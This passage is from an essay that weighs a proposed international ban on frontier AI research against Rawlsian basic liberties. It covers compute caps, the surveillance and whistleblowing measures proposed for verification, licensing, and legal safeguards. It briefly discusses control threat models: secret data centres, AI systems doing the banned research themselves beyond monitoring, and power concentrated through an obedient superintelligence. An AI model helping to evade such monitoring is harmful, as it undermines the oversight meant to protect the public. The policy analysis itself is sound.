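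Scher and colleagues included restrictions on research in their draft treaty because better methods would gradually let people train dangerous models with less compute than any fixed cap allows. A government would then have to keep lowering the cap or ban ideas by stopping people from inventing and sharing those methods.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, accepts this consequence, arguing that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also considers continued progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse, because people cannot unlearn a published method. A government could track researchers and interview them about their work, but this would fail if the researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate. Such monitoring would also be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

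How soon a government faces this choice depends on the pace of progress and on how far the cap is below the computation needed for the first dangerous model. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the first dangerous model needs a hundred times more computation than the cap allows, that margin would last more than four years at the slowest rate and a little over a year at the fastest. A cap alone might therefore be enough for a legislature that wanted only a year or two to prepare safeguards, but probably not for one that wanted to hold AI back for decades.

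In 2025, Barnett and two colleagues outlined a worldwide halt to making new AI chips. The halt could postpone the problem without restricting anyone's ideas, but it might not be a permanent solution, because better methods would make existing chips more useful.

If a government plans a permanent cap and knows the cap will fail without a ban on ideas, it has to defend the ban from the start, even if the cap alone would count as regulation. Someone who values research for its results would have to consider the loss of ideas as well as the loss of training runs.

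Mirror life poses the same kind of problem. Scientists who want to prevent mirror bacteria are debating limits on mirror ribosomes and long stretches of mirror DNA, which are harmless in themselves. In both fields, progress in research that nobody objects to for its own sake creates pressure to change where the limit is set. But biologists may be able to set the limit at a physical object, such as a ribosome, whereas an AI training method can be a page of equations.

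### Losses that nobody has measured

Nobody knows most of the quantities needed to weigh a cap's benefits against its harms. The number of training methods that would remain usable under a cap is one of the few that anyone has estimated, and it doesn't measure how many deaths the cap would prevent or cause.

The loss to medicine would depend on how much better future general models would be at medical research than existing ones. The draft treaty would leave existing models in use and exempt narrow medical systems, so people would keep the benefits they already have. The loss could still be enormous if larger models would have found cures many years sooner. Nobody has a reliable estimate of its size.

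A compute cap could help or hinder safety research. It would keep researchers from studying faults that appear only in larger models, but it would also give them more time to understand existing models before companies replaced them. Barnett's 36 methods are all ways to train models, so his figures do not show how much computation safety researchers need. A similar catalogue of the most useful safety findings would help, though it could not include future findings that require models above the cap.

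The claimed benefit is just as uncertain. Barnett writes that it is "likely worth trading some speed in AI progress" for safer development, but his data do not test this judgement. The biological cases do not supply the missing figure either. The recombinant DNA pause did little harm to research because it was short and scientists could soon resume most of the work in safer laboratories. The treaty's restrictions on AI research might last for decades and would forbid some topics outright, so it would be unreasonable to expect them to do as little harm.

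### Why AI is harder to pause than biology

When Berg and his colleagues stopped their experiments, they had no products or investors. Herbert Boyer, who signed the letter, helped found the biotechnology company Genentech two years later, and its share price doubled as soon as trading opened in October 1980. AI companies already earn large revenues and have built data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint, as they have against other regulation. Some AI companies and employees have asked for ways to slow down, but a company that stopped alone would lose customers to its rivals.

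NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so it could also enforce its rules by withholding grants. It had no such power over private companies, but they complied voluntarily. The companies that train frontier models do not depend on research grants, so a funding condition would barely affect them. A government that wanted to stop them would need a law or something with the same force. The limits biologists have mostly worked under are therefore milder than those proposed for AI, and are weak precedents for a prohibition.

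The number of people involved does not clearly make AI harder to control than recombinant DNA research. Watson said that the simplified method for recombining DNA "needed only a child's mind to master", whereas few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and a small number of factories make nearly all the most advanced chips. But this concentration makes it easier to control training, not the invention of new methods, since the transformer's inventors used less computing power than a single H100 provides. Governments could more easily monitor the largest training runs than the small experiments that would make a compute cap obsolete.

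AI is also unusually easy to copy. A frontier model may take 10,000 or more chips to train, but a few chips can run it. The weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Dangerous microbes also multiply, but they can't be sent over the internet. Developers routinely make many copies of a model during training, and Barnett notes that no one yet knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone. Once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, the danger would remain even if its developer stopped all further research.

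That is a good reason to act before such a model exists, but it does not establish when a government should act. Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and recommends acting early. But this argument would have justified a ban in 2020 as well as in 2026. It better supports the steps he proposes for now, such as locating the chips and developing reliable ways to monitor them. These would keep a later cap possible without forbidding any experiments.

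## Whether enforcement would infringe other basic liberties

A government that bans a kind of research has to find out whether people are still doing it. Even if research freedom is only an ordinary liberty, so that a sufficient public reason justifies the ban, the government may not enforce it by every means that works. Nobody has a basic liberty to evade taxes, for example, but the state may not open everyone's letters to catch tax evaders. If inspectors read a scientist's notes or influence whom she may work with, they might limit liberties that Rawls does count as basic. The priority of liberty then applies to the inspections, even if it does not apply to the ban.

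### What verification would ask of researchers

Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, has since listed 28 measures governments could use to detect or discourage forbidden AI research (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026). He leaves open which research they should forbid. He considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established AI companies, and academics or small groups who continue the research out of conviction.

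Inspectors could interview researchers and search their property, files and computers under international warrants. Researchers whose legal work resembles the banned kind would register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publishing them. Their work computers would run monitoring software, auditors would work full time in some of their offices, and a few researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their phones. Scher also considers lie detectors and sting operations. Other measures include automated checks on the code that laboratories write and on what people ask AI models to do.

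Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to detect secret projects. He suggests anonymous reporting channels, asylum for informants and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects. The draft treaty would also void any contract that stopped somebody from reporting a violation, which would give many employees more freedom to speak than they have now.

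Scher is unsure how well enforcement would work. He thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. They often need many chips to test whether an idea that works in a small experiment also works in a large one, and large clusters are easier to notice. Most people also obey the law. He guesses that criminalizing the research would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

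But early experiments need few chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every small cluster in the world. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI systems learn to do the research without human experts. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than monitoring people, but AI systems are easier to copy and harder to find than people are. A government that learns less from tracking chips has to rely more on watching people.

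### Association and occupation

The draft treaty would require states to stop people from hosting prohibited research or helping others to collaborate on it. Once the research is a crime, a separate ban on collaborating on it adds little, since the law already punishes conspiracy. But the treaty's wording also covers people who do no research themselves. A professor who runs a weekly seminar may not know whether a guest's talk will break rules that an office changed last month. The ban would affect which people meet if she cancels the talk or asks officials to approve it.

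Rawls protects freedom of association largely because people need it to live by their convictions. Its central range may therefore exclude a seminar on chip design, but it clearly covers a society of scientists who think the ban is a mistake. Inspectors would have reason to watch the society's members, who know the subject and dislike the law. Scher calls whistleblowing minimally invasive, and it does require less of the state than a search, but members will say less at meetings if they suspect one another of working for the government or hoping for a reward.

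Rawls lists free choice of occupation separately from the basic liberties, but he also says that denying people freedom of occupation violates the liberty of the person, as slavery and serfdom do. These statements are consistent if the basic liberty protects people from a state that assigns them jobs or shuts them out of work, but does not entitle them to any particular career. On this reading, a country can ban frontier AI research without violating freedom of occupation, just as it can close its chemical weapons laboratories.

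Monitoring researchers' careers is harder to reconcile with free choice of occupation. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let governments track the employment of people who once worked on restricted topics or who now work on neighbouring ones. Since the treaty has no end date, someone who trained models in her twenties might have to account for her jobs until she retired. If inspectors only recorded where she worked, she could still choose her jobs freely. But if employers avoided her because hiring her might bring in auditors, the monitoring would shut her out of much more work than the banned research.

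Scher and colleagues mention the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, as a less coercive precedent. It tried to stop nuclear expertise from spreading by keeping former Soviet scientists in peaceful work. Paying AI researchers to change fields would not limit anyone's liberty, so on Rawls's account a government should prefer it to surveillance if the two work equally well.

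### Private notes and conversations

Rawls does not list privacy as a basic liberty, but other liberties on his list protect part of it. The rule of law excludes arbitrary searches, and a scientist has little freedom of thought if an official reads whatever she writes while working out an idea.

A search warrant is the easiest of these measures to defend because inspectors need grounds for suspecting a particular person or place. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each warrant. Monitoring software, however, can be used on researchers whom nobody suspects. Scher would have automated tools do most of the reading and alert inspectors only to possible violations, which would greatly reduce the intrusion. But a researcher who knows that a program checks every draft may still avoid writing down a half-formed idea that resembles a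 forbidden one.

Lie detectors are harder to justify. The CIA requires its staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are a reliable way to screen people. Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 researchers are breaking the ban, and that a test flags 80% of them and 10% of the innocent. It would flag 80 guilty people and 990 innocent ones, so only about one in thirteen of those flagged would have broken the ban. The innocent ones would face searches and interviews because of a false result.

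### Criticising the ban

A critic can call a research ban unjust without revealing anything secret, but some of the best arguments against a ban are technical. Suppose a scientist believes that the international office has prohibited a method that could never help anyone build superintelligence. To convince other experts, she has to explain how the method works, but the treaty forbids her to publish that, so the public has only her word against the office's.

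Howard Morland, whose article on the hydrogen bomb led to the 1979 court case, made a similar complaint about nuclear secrecy. In a passage quoted in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), he objected that the law had removed from the First Amendment's protection "the only public policy that has ever risked the survival of the nation". A ban on publishing AI methods could have the same perverse result, because citizens would be least free to discuss the most dangerous technologies, where they most need to argue about policy.

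Rawls agrees with the legal scholar Vincent Blasi that free speech has a "checking value", because people can use it to control government misconduct. Review before publication weakens this check if the reviewers work for the office that a paper criticises.

Mark and Scher support secrecy for some AI research, but they expect American courts to presume such a scheme unconstitutional. To stop a publication in advance, the government must show that the publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The government failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for stopping publication because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human existence.

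### What licensing adds

Licensing lets research go ahead with permission, so it seems milder than a ban. But it also gives officials power over each applicant, which they may use for purposes unrelated to safety.

The American government's reviews of new models show how this can happen, although they mainly concern releases. The June executive order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls imposed on Anthropic less than two weeks later made the system voluntary in name only.

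Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision against Anthropic arbitrary because the government had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger. The company was already in a dispute with the administration, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the administration wanted to prevent harm or punish an opponent. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using one of the models. A university laboratory with many foreign doctoral students might lose more from such a rule than a company that could staff its projects with citizens.

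The administration finished its framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that the big companies have read the rules, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the rules (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that the public still did not know which models the framework covers.

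Rawls counts the liberties that make up the rule of law as basic, and people can hardly have them if they cannot find out what the law requires. Secret criteria are therefore objectionable even if officials apply them fairly. Such criteria can also threaten the fair value of the political liberties. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which the government secretly gives the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats. The Center does not say this has happened, but such favoritism would be hard to detect without public rules.

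Public rules can also favour large organisations. One of Scher's measures is to collect signed statements from perhaps five employees in different divisions, confirming that nobody is doing banned research. A large company could easily comply, but a professor with three students might not be able to, because the group has no divisions.

A published limit on training compute would make favouritism harder, because officials would have to apply the same number to everyone. But Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* calls such a limit "a screen, not a definition of risk", since further training can change what a model can do with little computation. Regulators who want to judge the danger itself will need some discretion, so the people they regulate will need protection against its abuse.

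### Would enforcement affect only a few people?

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse a system that centralises AI facilities and tracks researchers. They think that multilateral controls, narrowly defined powers and transparency would reduce this danger. They describe the research limits as narrow and hope the damage outside AI would be negligible. A defender of the treaty could add that tracking would cover few people. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development, though they use these figures to argue that tracking is feasible.

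Their main reply is that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule than the treaty does. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, with little to stop them from keeping that power permanently. The treaty would give governments time to prepare for this danger.

Comparing the treaty with the present course is the right kind of argument for a Rawlsian, because it defends a loss of basic liberties as the way to prevent a greater loss. But the argument depends on disputed forecasts about superintelligence, and even if the treaty is better than doing nothing, some of its measures may be unnecessary. If monitoring chips and protecting whistleblowers were enough, a government could not justify reading researchers' notes as well.

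The small number of researchers affected is a weaker defence. Basic liberties belong equally to every citizen, so a government may not violate them just because only 5,000 people are affected. The number could also grow. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions know the basics of the subject. Scher and colleagues concede that the limits may have to be "somewhat broad within AI", and better training methods could put dangerous research within reach of more people. One of Scher's measures would affect the general public from the start, because it would check everything people ask AI models on monitored chips. Companies already scan for some prohibited uses, but under this measure governments would require and verify the scanning.

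The draft treaty would let a researcher's home state oversee her interviews with American and Chinese inspectors to prevent misconduct. That oversight might protect her from foreign officials, but not from her own government. Scher himself warns that, without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use some of his measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

### Safeguards

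Fair procedure cannot by itself turn a restriction into a regulation. A law that forbade people to argue for socialism would be incompatible with free speech even if it guaranteed a prompt hearing before an honest judge. But if a law lets researchers investigate any topic and requires permission only for dangerous experiments, fair procedure can stop officials from turning it into a ban by repeatedly refusing permission.

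Mark and Scher list four requirements for licensing that affects speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing of them.

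Researchers also need a hearing before they lose a licence. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might be at fault. Courts allow officials to act before a hearing in an emergency, for example by seizing diseased food. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an imminently dangerous AI model similarly, with the developer getting its hearing afterwards.

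Faster regulation can be less open to the public. Mark and Scher calculate that one federal paperwork review can take up to 208 days, which they consider far too slow for AI. They would exempt AI regulators from several procedures, including the usual duty to invite public comments on new rules. A researcher would benefit from a quick decision on her application but lose a chance to object to the rules that govern it.

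Mark and Scher suggest licences that lapse unless renewed, which would make researchers justify their work again. If a ban instead lapsed unless legislators renewed it, the government would have to justify the ban again. Supporters of a ban may worry that a deadlocked legislature would let it end when the danger was greatest. Regular court review could reduce that risk while still requiring the government to produce current evidence.

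The table compares the draft treaty with two sets of recommendations for American law.

| Safeguard | Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Mark and Scher | Center for American Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Numerical caps; an office draws the line between controlled and prohibited topics | Yes | Clear requirements and mandatory disclosure |
| Independent review | No court; the American and Chinese council can veto decisions | Courts | Courts, and perhaps Congress |
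| Appeal by a researcher | She can ask the office to clarify or change a boundary, but only states can bring disputes | A hearing, normally before a licence ends | Access to the courts |
| Expiry | Emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them; reviews every three years, but no end date | Licences lapse, but no end date for limits | Temporary power to restrict models |
| Exemption for safety research | Possible, with official approval | Not proposed | Not proposed |
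| Exemption for criticism | Only protection for people who report violations | Not proposed, but secrecy only for direct, immediate and irreparable threats | Not proposed |

None of the three has a general exemption for criticism. A workable exemption might let a scientist publish any conclusion about the ban, including that a prohibited method is harmless, as long as she withheld the details someone would need to use the method dangerously. If she and the office disagreed about which details to withhold, a court could decide after independent experts had read the full paper, and the office would bear the burden of proof. Most citizens would then have to trust the experts instead of the office she was criticising.
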